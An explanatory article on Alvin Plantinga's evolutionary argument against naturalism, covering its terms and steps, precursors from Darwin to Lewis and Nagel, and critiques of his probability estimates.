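# The evolutionary argument against naturalism and the reliability of evolved minds

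## What is the evolutionary argument against naturalism?

The evolutionary argument against naturalism concerns two views that many people hold together. One is naturalism, roughly the view that there is no God. The other is that human beings, including their minds, are products of evolution. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga first published the argument in 1991 and reworked it over the next two decades. He contends that unguided evolution gives little assurance that human minds form true beliefs. He thinks a person who accepts both views and sees this has a reason to distrust their own mind, and therefore everything they believe, including those two views.

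The argument is short, but it depends on a handful of terms that Plantinga uses in a particular way.

### Naturalism, evolution and reliability

N stands for naturalism, which Plantinga defines in *Evolution versus Naturalism* (2010) as the belief that there is no such person as God or anything like God. This is stronger than atheism, since a follower of Hegel who believes in the Absolute may well be an atheist but is not a naturalist in this sense. Plantinga admits that the definition is vague about how godlike a thing must be before believing in it disqualifies someone, and instead gives Bertrand Russell, Daniel Dennett and Richard Dawkins as examples of naturalists. In *Content and Natural Selection* (2011), he widened N slightly to include the view that such a being exists but has no causal role in the world. He usually also includes materialism about human beings, the view that a person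 is a material thing with no immaterial soul, because, he says, nearly all naturalists accept it. Much of the later argument depends on that addition, which a naturalist who is not a materialist could fairly reject.

E is the claim that our cognitive faculties arose by the processes that current evolutionary theory describes, chiefly natural selection and genetic drift working on random mutation. E alone leaves open whether anyone guided the process. Plantinga says that biologists call a mutation random when it does not arise from the organism's design plan, so God could still have arranged it. Adding N rules that out, so N&E amounts to the claim that our minds evolved unguided.

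R is the claim that our cognitive faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, are reliable, meaning that the great majority of the beliefs they produce are true. *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (Plantinga, 2007) sets the threshold at three out of four to make this definite. A high proportion of true beliefs is not quite enough for reliability, though. A thermometer stuck at 72 degrees Fahrenheit is right nearly all the time in a place where it is nearly always 72 degrees, but it is not reliable, because it would give the same reading in freezing weather.

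P(R|N&E) combines the three letters into a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is the case. Suppose a commuter keeps a record for 200 working days. It snowed on 10 of them, the bus came late on 20, and both happened on 5. The probability of a late bus given snow is 5 out of 10, or one half, although the bus is late on only one day in ten overall. The probability of snow given a late bus is different, at 5 out of 20, or a quarter. P(R|N&E) is the probability that our faculties are reliable on the supposition that naturalism is true and that we evolved. This can differ from the probability that they are reliable, all things considered, so someone can be quite sure of R and still think P(R|N&E) is low, as Plantinga does. He means an objective probability, not anyone's degree of confidence, and he allows that it may be inscrutable, meaning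 that one cannot reasonably assign it even a rough value.

### Content and defeaters

The content of a belief is what must be the case for the belief to be true. Plantinga's example is a man in an armchair who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge. The content of his belief is that there is a beer in the fridge, and if his flatmate drank the last one that morning, the belief is false. Most of us would explain his walk to the kitchen partly by that content. For a materialist, the belief is also a structure in his brain, with a certain number of neurons connected in a certain way and firing at certain rates. The belief therefore has both content and neural properties, which are very different, and philosophers disagree about whether the content helps cause him to get up.

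A defeater is something a person believes or learns that makes it irrational to keep holding another belief. In Plantinga's example, you believe that a man is an excellent swimmer because you know he is a lifeguard. Then you learn that 45 percent of Frisian lifeguards swim poorly, and you know that he is Frisian (from the north of the Netherlands), so you have a defeater for your belief. Later you find out that he graduated from the Department of Lifeguarding at the University of Leeuwarden, which graduates only excellent swimmers. This is a defeater for the defeater, and you can return to your original belief.

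The statistic removes your reason for thinking this man an excellent swimmer, but it doesn't show that he swims badly. On those figures, he is still more likely than not to be at least a passable swimmer. Philosophers call this kind of defeater an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. Plantinga gives an example of a rebutting defeater in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), where someone thinks he sees a sheep in a field and then hears from the field's owner that there are no sheep in it.

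Whether new information defeats a belief depends on what else the person believes. If the person thinks the owner often jokes about sheep, the owner's word changes nothing. Plantinga says that someone who holds two beliefs without noticing how one bears on the other has only a potential defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes defeaters that are states of the believer's own mind from facts the believer is unaware of that merely keep a true belief from counting as knowledge. Plantinga's argument uses the first kind, since it concerns what a person can rationally believe given their other beliefs.

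### How selection reaches belief

Hares that bolt at the sight of a fox leave more young than hares that linger. If the difference is heritable, the neural wiring that makes a hare bolt becomes more common over the generations. Supposing that hares have beliefs, a hare that runs because of false beliefs about foxes is more likely to survive than one that has true beliefs but doesn't run. Natural selection therefore acts directly on behaviour, and on beliefs only through their effects on behaviour.

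Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who thinks that neuroscience should reform much of philosophy, concluded from this that true belief is not a goal of human nervous systems (*Epistemology in The Age of Neuroscience*, 1987). In the passage that Plantinga quotes, she writes that a nervous system's main task is to get the body parts where they should be, so that the animal can feed, flee, fight and reproduce. She says that a more elaborate way of representing the world is an advantage as long as it suits the animal's way of life and improves its chances of survival, and that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost." Plantinga takes her to be suggesting that P(R|N&E) is low, and he finds the same worry in one of Darwin's letters.

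The remark does not go as far as that by itself. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, put Churchland's point as an equation between two conditional probabilities. For any set of beliefs B:

P(B evolves | B produces adaptive behaviour, and B is true) = P(B evolves | B produces adaptive behaviour, and B is false)

Once we know that the behaviour is adaptive, in other words, the truth of the beliefs behind it makes no further difference. But it does not follow that

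P(B evolves | B is true) = P(B evolves | B is false)

since true beliefs may be likelier to produce adaptive behaviour in the first place. Fitelson and Sober compare a barometer. If you already know that a storm is approaching, the reading tells you nothing more about whether it will rain tomorrow. If you do not know about the storm, the reading tells you a good deal.

Even if everything Churchland says about selection is true, we can still ask how often creatures with mostly false beliefs would do the right things. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, the outline of a lecture at Biola University, Plantinga contrasts Churchland and Darwin with W. V. Quine and Karl Popper, who both took the survival of our species as a reason to think that our beliefs are mostly right, or nearly so. Quine thought that animals that keep drawing the wrong lessons from experience tend to die before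 they breed.

### The argument in steps

Plantinga has stated the argument many times, with small differences. Its main line is this:

1. P(R|N&E) is low or inscrutable.
2. Anyone who accepts N&E and sees that step 1 is true has a defeater for R.
3. The doubt about R spreads to every belief that this person takes their cognitive faculties to have produced, and that is every belief they hold.
4. N&E is one of those beliefs, so this person has a defeater for N&E.
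5. Nothing can defeat this defeater in turn. N&E is therefore self-defeating, and no one who sees the connection can rationally accept it.

For step 1, Plantinga asks the reader to imagine creatures rather like us on a planet rather like Earth. They form beliefs and reason, and they evolved with no God overseeing the process. Assuming their behaviour is mostly adaptive, he asks how likely it is that their beliefs are mostly true. He considers the ways belief might be related to behaviour and concludes that the probability is either below one half or impossible to estimate. He uses imaginary creatures to keep our natural confidence in our own minds from influencing the estimate. He then applies the result to us, on the grounds that our faculties have the same kind of origin as theirs.

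Step 2 is easier to accept for a low probability than for an inscrutable one, because not knowing how likely something is may not seem like a reason to stop believing it. Plantinga defends the inscrutable case with an example. You buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes at least some of his instruments unreliable. You have no idea what proportion. The thermometer outside your window reads 30 degrees, and you have no other information about the temperature. Plantinga expects you to agree that you should not believe it is 30 degrees, and he thinks a naturalist should likewise withhold belief in R, which is different from believing that R is false. Much of the criticism of the argument concerns this step, particularly whether a naturalist really has so little other information.

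In step 3, the doubt spreads to all of one's beliefs because they all came from the faculties one no longer trusts. *Warranted Christian Belief* argues that this includes the belief that one has a defeater, so the doubt also applies to itself, and a consistent sceptic has to be "skeptical all the way down".

In step 5, Plantinga argues that the naturalist can't settle the doubt by having her faculties tested. He imagines her visiting a cognitive-reliability laboratory at MIT, where scientists tell her that her faculties are reliable. She would be relying on those same faculties in believing that MIT exists, that she went there, and that the scientists told her what she remembers. Plantinga borrows a comparison from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that it is no use asking a man whether he is honest if his honesty is in doubt.

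### What Plantinga does and does not conclude

Plantinga argues that evolution conflicts with naturalism. His argument is not a case for creationism, though people sometimes mistake it for one. "I am not attacking the theory of evolution," he writes, and he adds that he sees no similar problem in believing both in God and that humans descended from simian ancestors.

The Biola outline describes Plantinga's reasoning as an argument "for the irrationality of N [naturalism], not for its falsehood". Even if every step is correct, naturalism could still be true, but nobody who had followed the argument could rationally believe it. The argument is not aimed at naturalists who have never considered the matter. Plantinga grants that many people who do not believe in God know a great deal, and says that they would lose this knowledge only by thinking the consequences through.

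Plantinga argues that naturalists' view of where their cognitive faculties came from gives them a positive reason to doubt those faculties, just as actually believing that one is a brain in a vat would. His argument therefore also differs from the familiar sceptical worry that we cannot prove we are not brains in vats, since he does not require anyone to prove that their faculties are reliable before trusting them.

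In one respect, Plantinga does claim more than the five steps support. Those steps concern the conjunction N&E, but he goes on to say that naturalism alone is self-defeating, because evolution is "the only game in town" for a naturalist who wants to explain the variety of life. Fitelson and Sober object that a naturalist whose evolutionary theory ran into trouble could look for a better scientific theory. That seems right as far as it goes, but Plantinga also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on evolution. In *Warranted Christian Belief* he applies the same reasoning to David Hume, whom he reads as having no opinion about how human minds came to exist, and concludes that the probability of R is inscrutable for Hume too. If that version works, the details of evolutionary theory matter less than the absence of any reason to think that something aimed our minds at truth.

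### The versions

Plantinga first published the argument in 1991, in an article in the journal *Logos*. Most of the early criticism addressed the version in the closing chapter of *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), a book about what turns true belief into knowledge. That chapter, "Is Naturalism Irrational?", contains two arguments. The "preliminary" argument is that N&E is probably false, given that our faculties are reliable. The "main" argument is the one set out above. Plantinga later acknowledged a mistake about probabilities in the preliminary argument, with thanks to Fitelson and Sober, and tried to repair it in 2000. He holds that the mistake does not affect the main argument.

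In 1994 Plantinga wrote "Naturalism Defeated", a long unpublished manuscript that critics discussed for years. It gives a fuller account of defeat, including three principles about when one belief defeats another. Fitelson and Sober complained that he never explains how the principles help show that N&E defeats R. James Beilby edited *Naturalism Defeated?* (2002), which collects eleven critical essays and Plantinga's replies.

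The case for step 1 changed over these years. The 1993 chapter distinguishes five ways in which belief might be related to behaviour, and its best-known passage describes a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from tigers for ridiculous reasons. By 2007 Plantinga had reduced the five to two: the content of a belief either helps to cause behaviour or does not. The 2011 restatements, in *Content and Natural Selection* and the book *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, rely mainly on materialism. Plantinga argues that if a belief is a structure in the brain, then its physical properties account for what it causes, and its content could be true or false without affecting survival. Feng (2011), in *Naturalized truth and Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism*, therefore states the first thesis of the latest version as the claim that, given materialism, evolved human cognitive mechanisms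 are unlikely to be reliable. Showing that Paul's strange beliefs would soon get him killed answers all or part of the 1993 chapter, but not the later version.

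## Who first doubted that evolved minds could be trusted?

Plantinga calls the worry behind the first step of his argument "Darwin's Doubt", after a letter Charles Darwin wrote in 1881. Several people raised similar worries in the years between Darwin and Plantinga, but their doubts differed. Darwin distrusted certain intuitions about the universe, while later writers asked how a brain made of atoms could reason at all.

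### Darwin's letter to William Graham

In *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, Darwin responded to the philosopher's book *The Creed of Science*, which he was reading. Graham held that the laws of nature imply purpose. Darwin could not see this, but he shared Graham's "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. He then confessed to a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals have any value. He asked whether anyone would trust "the convictions of a monkey's mind," if a monkey has any.

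In the letter, Darwin doubts the conviction that the universe did not come about by chance, which is a step towards theism. He therefore uses the doubt against roughly the view that Plantinga uses it to support, although the passage looks like a short version of Plantinga's argument when quoted alone.

Plantinga has acknowledged that Darwin probably meant to doubt religious and philosophical convictions, not everyday beliefs such as that the teapot is in the cupboard. He credits the philosophers Evan Fales and Omar Mirza with pointing this out. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, found the same restriction elsewhere in Darwin's writings. In 1860 Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton as a man on the question of God. In his autobiography he asked whether the human mind can be trusted when it draws "such grand conclusions"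 as a First Cause. In August 1881 he wrote to the civil servant T. H. Farrer that he had little faith in human intuitions, because the mind developed, "as I cannot doubt", from one like an animal's. Wollen observes that Darwin could hardly have called evolution beyond doubt if he thought it cast doubt on every belief. Wollen still finds Plantinga's argument persuasive, and the argument does not depend on Darwin's having agreed with it.

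Graham's reply to Darwin that summer is closer to the modern debate. He defended intuition by pointing out that our reasoning also developed from that of animals, and that nobody distrusts it on that account. But if animal ancestry is a good reason to distrust intuition, it looks like a good reason to distrust reasoning too. To avoid that conclusion, Darwin would have needed a relevant difference between the two. Graham's letter suggests one. People can compare what their five senses report, but he saw no way to get a similar consensus about intuitions.

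### Balfour and Haldane

Arthur Balfour, a philosopher and future British prime minister, turned the doubt against naturalism itself in an 1895 book. He argued that if naturalism is true, our premises are ultimately the products of colliding atoms. Atoms have no bias towards truth, and they are more likely to produce wrong premises than right ones, since there are many ways to be wrong and only one to be right. We therefore cannot trust our premises or what we conclude from them. We cannot correct them either, because we would need other premises with a better origin, and there are none. The theory about atoms is one of these conclusions, so even the doubts it raises are insecure.

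Much of Plantinga's argument is already here, including the point that the doubt also applies to the belief that gave rise to it. The weak point is the claim about atoms. We can judge how probable error is by counting the ways of being wrong only if each way is as likely to come about as the truth, and a naturalist will say that natural selection has changed those probabilities.

In the second chapter of *Theism and Thought* (1923), Balfour answered this reply by arguing that selection begins too late and ends too early. It begins too late because it needs organisms that reproduce and vary, and a vast stretch of blind physical history came before them. This objection is weak, because selection can sort organisms however they came to exist. Balfour thought selection ends too early because it could favour the wits needed for hunting and fighting but not a talent for abstract knowledge. Philosophers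 and saints, after all, have not been especially successful at raising large families. This objection is stronger, but it gives us a reason to doubt our theories, not our ability to recognise a predator.

Balfour also separated the causes of a belief from the reasons for it. He said that, according to naturalism, every belief has causes, and if we trace them back far enough, none of them is a reason. He asked "by what incredible coincidence" science would then turn out to be true. He answered that something had guided the causes.

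The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane raised a similar worry without mentioning evolution. In his 1920s essay "When I am Dead", he wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true, and therefore no reason to suppose that his brain was made of atoms. In his introduction to *On Being the Right Size*, a selection of Haldane's essays, the biologist John Maynard Smith thought that Haldane would have rejected this claim later in life.

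In *Why I am a Materialist*, Haldane (1940) recalled having asked "what guarantee have I that my thoughts are logical" if they obey physical and chemical laws. He credited Friedrich Engels, Lenin and recent science with changing his mind. He now thought of the mind as a physical process in the brain that reacts when the rest of the world acts on it. He suggested that a statement is true to the extent that it calls up mental images that correspond to reality. This explains how something in a brain could be true, but it doesn't guarantee that his thoughts are logical.

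Haldane returned to the question in 1954 and compared the brain to a computer, which obeys the laws of physics and the laws of logic at the same time. The comparison refutes his original claim, because the fact that physical causes determine every step of a calculation is not in itself a reason to distrust the answer. But engineers design computers to respect logic, so the comparison doesn't show how likely an undesigned brain is to do so.

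### Lewis, Anscombe and the two senses of "because"

The best-known version before Plantinga's is the argument from reason, which the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis gave in the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947). Lewis quoted Haldane's remark there. He began by noting that we discount a belief once we learn that its source is wholly irrational. If a man thinks his neighbour's dog is dangerous only because a different dog frightened him in childhood, we give his opinion no weight, although the dog may be dangerous. Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, all thoughts have irrational causes, so all are equally worthless, including the thought that naturalism is true.

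On 2 February 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe read a reply to Lewis at the Socratic Club in Oxford. She was a Catholic and had no wish to defend naturalism, but she thought his argument was bad. She mainly objected that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Wishful thinking is an irrational cause that we know tends to lead people into error. The firing of neurons is non-rational, and it doesn't suggest that the resulting belief is mistaken. She also asked what Lewis meant by "valid" reasoning. We tell good arguments from bad ones by examining them, and a naturalist can do that too.

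Anscombe's third objection was that "why" and "because" have several meanings. If someone asks why Peter is boiling water, "because he wants tea" may be a complete answer, although a physicist asking the same question would want to hear about heat. The two answers are compatible, and so are an account of what happened in someone's brain and an account of their reasons for what they think. Anscombe held that if a man has good reasons, and they really are his reasons, his thought is rational whatever caused it.

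Lewis accepted much of this and rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition, using the distinction that Anscombe had accused him of missing. DePoe, in *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism*, gives Lewis's examples. In "Grandpa is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word "because" introduces a cause. In "Grandpa must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground, meaning a reason for thinking that he is ill, rather than the cause of his illness.

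Lewis then observed that a ground does not produce a belief merely by being a good ground. A person can think "This is glass" and draw none of the conclusions that follow from it. When someone does draw one, Lewis thought, they must believe it because they see that it follows. But if naturalism is true, an unbroken series of physical causes already accounts for the belief, and he concluded that seeing that it follows would then play no part in producing it.

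Anscombe's distinction between irrational and non-rational causes defeats the 1947 version, which works only if being caused by neurons discredits a belief as much as being caused by a phobia does. The 1960 version is harder to dismiss. Anscombe herself required that the reasons really be the man's own, and it is not obvious what that means. A juror might have excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty and yet believe it out of spite. If he differs from an honest juror because the evidence produced the honest juror's belief, then causes matter, and a naturalist should explain how grasping a reason can cause a belief.

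The natural reply is that seeing that a conclusion follows is itself an event in the brain, and so is part of the chain of physical causes. DePoe has two answers. The first is that a belief has countless logical consequences, whereas a given physical cause has only one effect. That seems weak, because a naturalist need only hold that a brain in a particular state draws a particular conclusion, and people never draw all the conclusions open to them anyway. The second is that the physical properties of the brain state fully account for its effects, so its content causes nothing. This is a serious difficulty, and Plantinga's later versions rely on something very like it. Lewis's argument therefore leaves an unsolved problem about how reasons can be causes, but it falls well short of the proof he hoped for, that naturalism refutes itself.

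### Taylor's stones

In *Metaphysics* (1963), the American philosopher Richard Taylor asked his readers to imagine looking out of a train window and seeing white stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. Almost anyone would assume that somebody had arranged them. Taylor allowed that the stones might have rolled into that pattern by accident over the centuries, and that a passenger could consistently believe this. But the passenger could not reasonably believe it and also conclude, from the stones alone, that the train is entering Wales.

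Taylor thought that our senses and powers of thought are in the same position, because we rely on them to learn about other things and don't just admire them as we might an odd arrangement of stones. He thought it irrational to rely on them in this way while believing that they came about without any purpose. He did not claim to have shown that they have a purpose. Like Plantinga, he argued that two beliefs cannot rationally be held together, and a person could give up either one.

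The passenger has an undercutting defeater. The train may well be entering Wales, but the stones no longer give any reason to think so, because they would have rolled into the same places wherever the border was. The message is unreliable because nothing connects it to the train's location, and a purpose is only one way to supply such a connection. We can tell a tree's age by counting its rings, though nobody arranged them to record it. If landslides regularly carried off any arrangement of stones that misled travellers, a message that had lasted for centuries would deserve some trust, even though nobody wrote it. Natural selection may have filtered our senses in a somewhat similar way, since an animal that mistakes a cliff edge for level ground tends not to leave descendants. Taylor's example shows that a naturalist needs some such connection between our faculties and the truth, but it doesn't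 show that selection fails to provide one.

### Reppert, Hasker and Nagel

In *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003), Victor Reppert divided the argument from reason into several arguments. One concerns how a physical state can be about anything, another how a thought can have effects because of its content, and another how the laws of logic can affect what a person thinks. A further argument concerns whether our rational faculties are reliable, which is Plantinga's topic. The division is useful because a reply to one argument may not answer the others.

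William Hasker's *The Emergent Self* (1999) addresses naturalists who define good reasoning as whatever kind usually leads to truth. In a passage that DePoe quotes, Hasker objects that we could not identify those kinds just by checking results, because many invalid arguments have true conclusions and many valid ones have false conclusions. To sort them, we already need to see what follows from what. He seems right that a record of past successes can't replace logical insight, but the claim that a physical system cannot have such insight is a separate one. Hasker himself holds that the mind emerges from the brain and has causal powers that physics alone would not predict.

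Thomas Nagel is an atheist, so the worry is not limited to religious writers. In *The Last Word* (1997) and *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argued that an evolutionary account of reason can't justify our trust in reason, because we have to use reason to assess the account. He thought perception was different, since we can reason about how far to trust our eyes. He suggested that nature might contain laws that favour the appearance of minds, without anyone having intended it. He accepts naturalism in Plantinga's sense but rejects the usual account of evolution, so Plantinga's argument against holding the two together does not apply to him.

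### How Lewis's question differs from Plantinga's

Plantinga calls Lewis's argument an ancestor of his own, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Epistemological Objections to Materialism*, Koons separates two kinds of objection. The first, which he calls transcendental, is that knowledge is impossible if materialism is true. The second is that anyone who believes materialism thereby has a defeater for what they take themselves to know. Lewis's argument is of the first kind and Plantinga's is of the second.

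Lewis doubts that a purely physical process could be an inference at all. If he is right, naturalism rules out reasoning, however our brains came to exist and however often they get things right. Plantinga grants, for the sake of argument, that evolved creatures have beliefs and reason from them, and asks how probable it is that most of those beliefs are true. DePoe notes that Plantinga's argument neither assumes nor concludes that unguided evolution could not produce reliable minds.

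Two of DePoe's examples show that a belief can be reliable without being based on reasons, and vice versa. The first, from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, is an imaginary Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp does not know that the device is there or why he has these beliefs. They are reliable, but he has not inferred them from anything. In the second example, a computer simulation deceives a man into believing that there are five apple trees in front of him, and he infers that the number of trees is odd. His inference is good even though there are no trees.

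DePoe uses the man in the simulation to argue that rational belief does not require reliable faculties, and that Lewis therefore chose the better standard. But the man is rational only because he doesn't know he is in a simulation. If someone he had good reason to trust told him, he ought to stop believing in the trees. Plantinga's argument is about people who, like the man after he is told, have learned something about the origin of their faculties that seems to count against trusting those faculties.

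The two arguments therefore need different answers. An explanation of how a brain can follow a reason would answer Lewis, but Plantinga could still ask how many of a creature's beliefs are true, since a creature can reason faultlessly from false premises. Evidence that selection favours true beliefs would bear directly on Plantinga's probability, but Lewis would reply that a brain might be full of true beliefs without having inferred any of them.

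## Why would unguided selection make reliable minds improbable?

Plantinga starts with his imaginary creatures when estimating P(R|N&E) because we already believe that our own faculties are reliable. If we use that belief in the estimate, the answer will be high whatever unguided evolution is like, because we will be estimating the probability of R given N, E and R itself.

Draper's reply to Plantinga, *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism* (2007), explains that the question is how likely reliable minds were "beforehand". A lottery winner can still say that she had one chance in a million before the draw. Draper adds that we can't set aside everything we know, or we would have nothing to reason from. We may assume that the creatures have beliefs and mostly behave in ways that help them survive, but we leave out any specific evidence that their beliefs are true.

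### Four ways belief might bear on behaviour

Selection acts on what these creatures do, so the estimate depends on how their beliefs affect their behaviour. Plantinga lists four possibilities, exactly one of which must hold:

1. Beliefs do not cause behaviour (epiphenomenalism).
2. Beliefs cause behaviour, but not by virtue of their content (semantic epiphenomenalism).
3. Beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their content, but the creatures would be better off without them.
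4. Beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their content, and this helps the creatures survive.

Plantinga illustrates epiphenomenalism with the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley's claim that consciousness can no more affect the body than a steam whistle can affect a locomotive's engine. If beliefs are like that, selection cannot select against the false ones, and Plantinga concludes that reliability is improbable. Fitelson and Sober think this conclusion is too strong. In some human populations, resistance to malaria goes together with anaemia because one gene causes both, although neither causes the other. Similarly, a single brain event might cause both a belief and a movement, and selection for the movement would then also affect beliefs. Fitelson and Sober say nobody can tell in advance how probable reliability would be in that case. Plantinga partly agrees, since he allows that the probability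 may be inscrutable.

Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, illustrates semantic epiphenomenalism with an example that Plantinga took from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Someone reads a poem so loudly that a glass breaks. The sound of the words breaks the glass, and their meaning plays no part. If beliefs likewise cause behavior without their content playing a part, selection again cannot favor true beliefs over false ones.

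Harmful beliefs could persist much as sickle-cell anaemia does, because the genes that cause them also have some benefit. Plantinga considers this very unlikely and leaves it out of his calculation.

The remaining possibility is the common-sense one. Plantinga grants only for the sake of argument that minds would be reliable in this case, because he thinks a false belief combined with an odd desire can produce the right action, as when Paul runs from the tiger. Fitelson and Sober reply that selection can work only on variants that actually occur. Zebras don't shoot lions because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running away works better. Similarly, we can't infer how many useful false beliefs our ancestors were likely to have from how many a philosopher can invent.

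### The weighted average

Since exactly one of the possibilities must hold, P(R|N&E) is a weighted average. We take the probability of R under each possibility, multiply it by the probability of that possibility, and add up the results. Plantinga simplifies this by writing C for the claim that content helps to cause behaviour, and −C for its denial, which covers both kinds of epiphenomenalism:

P(R|N&E) = P(R|N&E&C) × P(C|N&E) + P(R|N&E&−C) × P(−C|N&E)

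He gives C a probability of only 0.3, because he finds it hard to see how the content of a brain structure could make any difference to what the structure causes. That leaves 0.7 for −C. He puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.9 if content matters and at 0.2 if it does not. The 0.9 is a concession, since in 1993 he had said only that the figure might be somewhat above one half. The result is:

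(0.9 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

Plantinga calls the idea of a calculation "laughable" and offers the numbers only as rough estimates. He is wrong to say that they can change considerably without much effect on the outcome, as the third row below shows. The first three rows use his own figures.

| Probability that content matters | Probability of R if it does | Probability of R if it does not | Result |
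|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

Plantinga gives the 0.55 in a note and doesn't mention that it is above one half, although he concludes in the main text that P(R|N&E) is below one half or inscrutable. If we keep his other figures, the result passes one half once the probability that content matters exceeds three sevenths, or about 0.43. That is not far from his figure of 0.3, which he admits could easily be wrong. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how likely it is, given materialism, that content does nothing, which the calculation cannot determine.

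Neels points out that most people find the common-sense view far more plausible than its rivals, and he sees nothing in naturalism or evolution that should change their minds. Many naturalists even object to dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, because it would leave the mind with no causal role. Plantinga could reply that our confidence in the common-sense view comes from our own case, which the imaginary population was meant to exclude. But he arrives at 0.7 by reasoning generally about how a material creature's beliefs could cause its movements, and a naturalist may do the same and reach a different number.

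Draper grants for the sake of argument that reliability is improbable if the content of beliefs does not affect behavior, and argues that it is probable if content does. He thinks we cannot tell beforehand which is the case, so he calls the overall probability inscrutable. That seems the fairest reading of this calculation. On Plantinga's figures, the overall probability lies between 0.2 and 0.9.

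Given this ignorance, we could apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them. Neels suggests that Plantinga needs something like it to rule out the common-sense weighting. But the answer then depends on how we count the alternatives. Suppose the probability of reliability is 0.9 on the common-sense view and 0.2 on every other. Equal weights give 0.34 for the five possibilities of the 1993 version, about 0.38 for the four listed above, and 0.55 for the choice between C and −C. Philosophers call puzzles of this kind Bertrand paradoxes, and Fitelson and Sober say that nobody has ever stated a consistent version of the principle.

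### A thousand beliefs

Draper had defended what he calls sensible naturalism, on which beliefs affect behaviour by virtue of their content, and having a certain content is not the same as having certain physical properties. In *Against "Sensible" Naturalism*, Plantinga (2007) uses another calculation to argue that reliability is improbable even on this view.

Plantinga imagines the first creature ever to have a belief, say an early member of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Some property of the worm's nervous system causes a useful movement and also gives rise to a belief. Selection preserves the property because the movement is useful. Plantinga sees no reason why the belief should be true, or even be about the worm's surroundings. He compares it to his believing, in a dream, that he is climbing a rock face in Yosemite. His brain state may well be good for him, but the belief is false. He therefore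 puts the probability that the worm's belief is true at about one half, and he thinks the same holds for later beliefs and other species.

Reliability requires about three quarters of a creature's beliefs to be true, which is very unlikely if it has many beliefs and each has an independent 0.5 chance of being true. The chance of at least three heads in four coin tosses is 5 in 16, but the chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is about 2 percent. For 100 beliefs, the chance that at least 75 are true is below one in a million. For 1,000 beliefs, the chance that at least 750 are true is below 10<sup>-58</sup>, which is less than the chance of tossing 190 heads in a row. The mathematician Paul Zwier calculated the figures for 100 and 1,000 beliefs for Plantinga.

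This result does not fit well with the weighted average. The worm argument is supposed to work even if content causes behaviour, the case where Plantinga had conceded 0.9. If he is right about the worm, he should withdraw that concession, and then no choice of weights will bring the total near one half. His 0.2 also looks too high, since *Naturalism vs. Evolution* defends a low figure in that case because each belief is as likely to be false as true. The second calculation therefore makes the first unnecessary, provided that the beliefs are independent and each has a probability of one half.

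### Are the beliefs independent?

The calculation requires beliefs to be independent, meaning that learning that some are true does not change the probability that the others are. Coin tosses are independent in this way, but a creature's beliefs are not, because they come from shared faculties. If it sees distances accurately, most of its beliefs about distance will be true, and if it sees them poorly, many will be false.

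Suppose evolution has given a creature a faculty that is right either 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time, and we think the two equally likely. The probability that any one belief is true is then (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5, as Plantinga says. But learning that one belief is true gives us some evidence that the creature has the better faculty, and raises the probability that the next belief is true to 0.82. Out of 1,000 beliefs, the better faculty will almost certainly get at least 750 right, and the worse one almost certainly won't. The chance that the creature's faculty is reliable is therefore about one half, even though each belief, considered on its own, has a 0.5 probability of being true.

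A defender might say that I-was-right-or-wrong faculties of this sort are artificial.

We can instead treat every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each belief still has a 0.5 probability of being true, and the chance of reliability is about one quarter.

Plantinga anticipates the objection, saying that even if the beliefs are as dependent on one another as they can be, P(R|N&E) cannot exceed one half, which he considers low enough to give the naturalist a defeater. That limit holds if the beliefs are all true together or all false together, but not in general. A creature might have a two-thirds chance of a faculty that is right exactly three quarters of the time, and a one-third chance of a faculty that is always wrong. Each belief would still have a probability of 0.5, but the chance of reliability would be two thirds, the highest possible. This case is contrived and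 the correction is small. Dropping the independence assumption matters more, because it may raise the probability from less than 10<sup>-58</sup> to an even chance, which would give anyone a much weaker reason to distrust their own mind.

### Where does the one half come from?

Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, objects to the figure of 0.5. He imagines an employer who hires a watchman, John, to spot wanted criminals. Because John has no track record, the employer gives each of his reports a 0.5 probability of being correct. The employer then calculates that a long series of correct reports is extremely improbable, concludes that John is unreliable, and fires him. The example does not match Plantinga's calculation exactly, because Plantinga requires only three quarters of the beliefs to be true, not all of them. But the employer would make the same mistake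 with Plantinga's threshold, because he would still be treating his own ignorance about John as evidence that John is unreliable.

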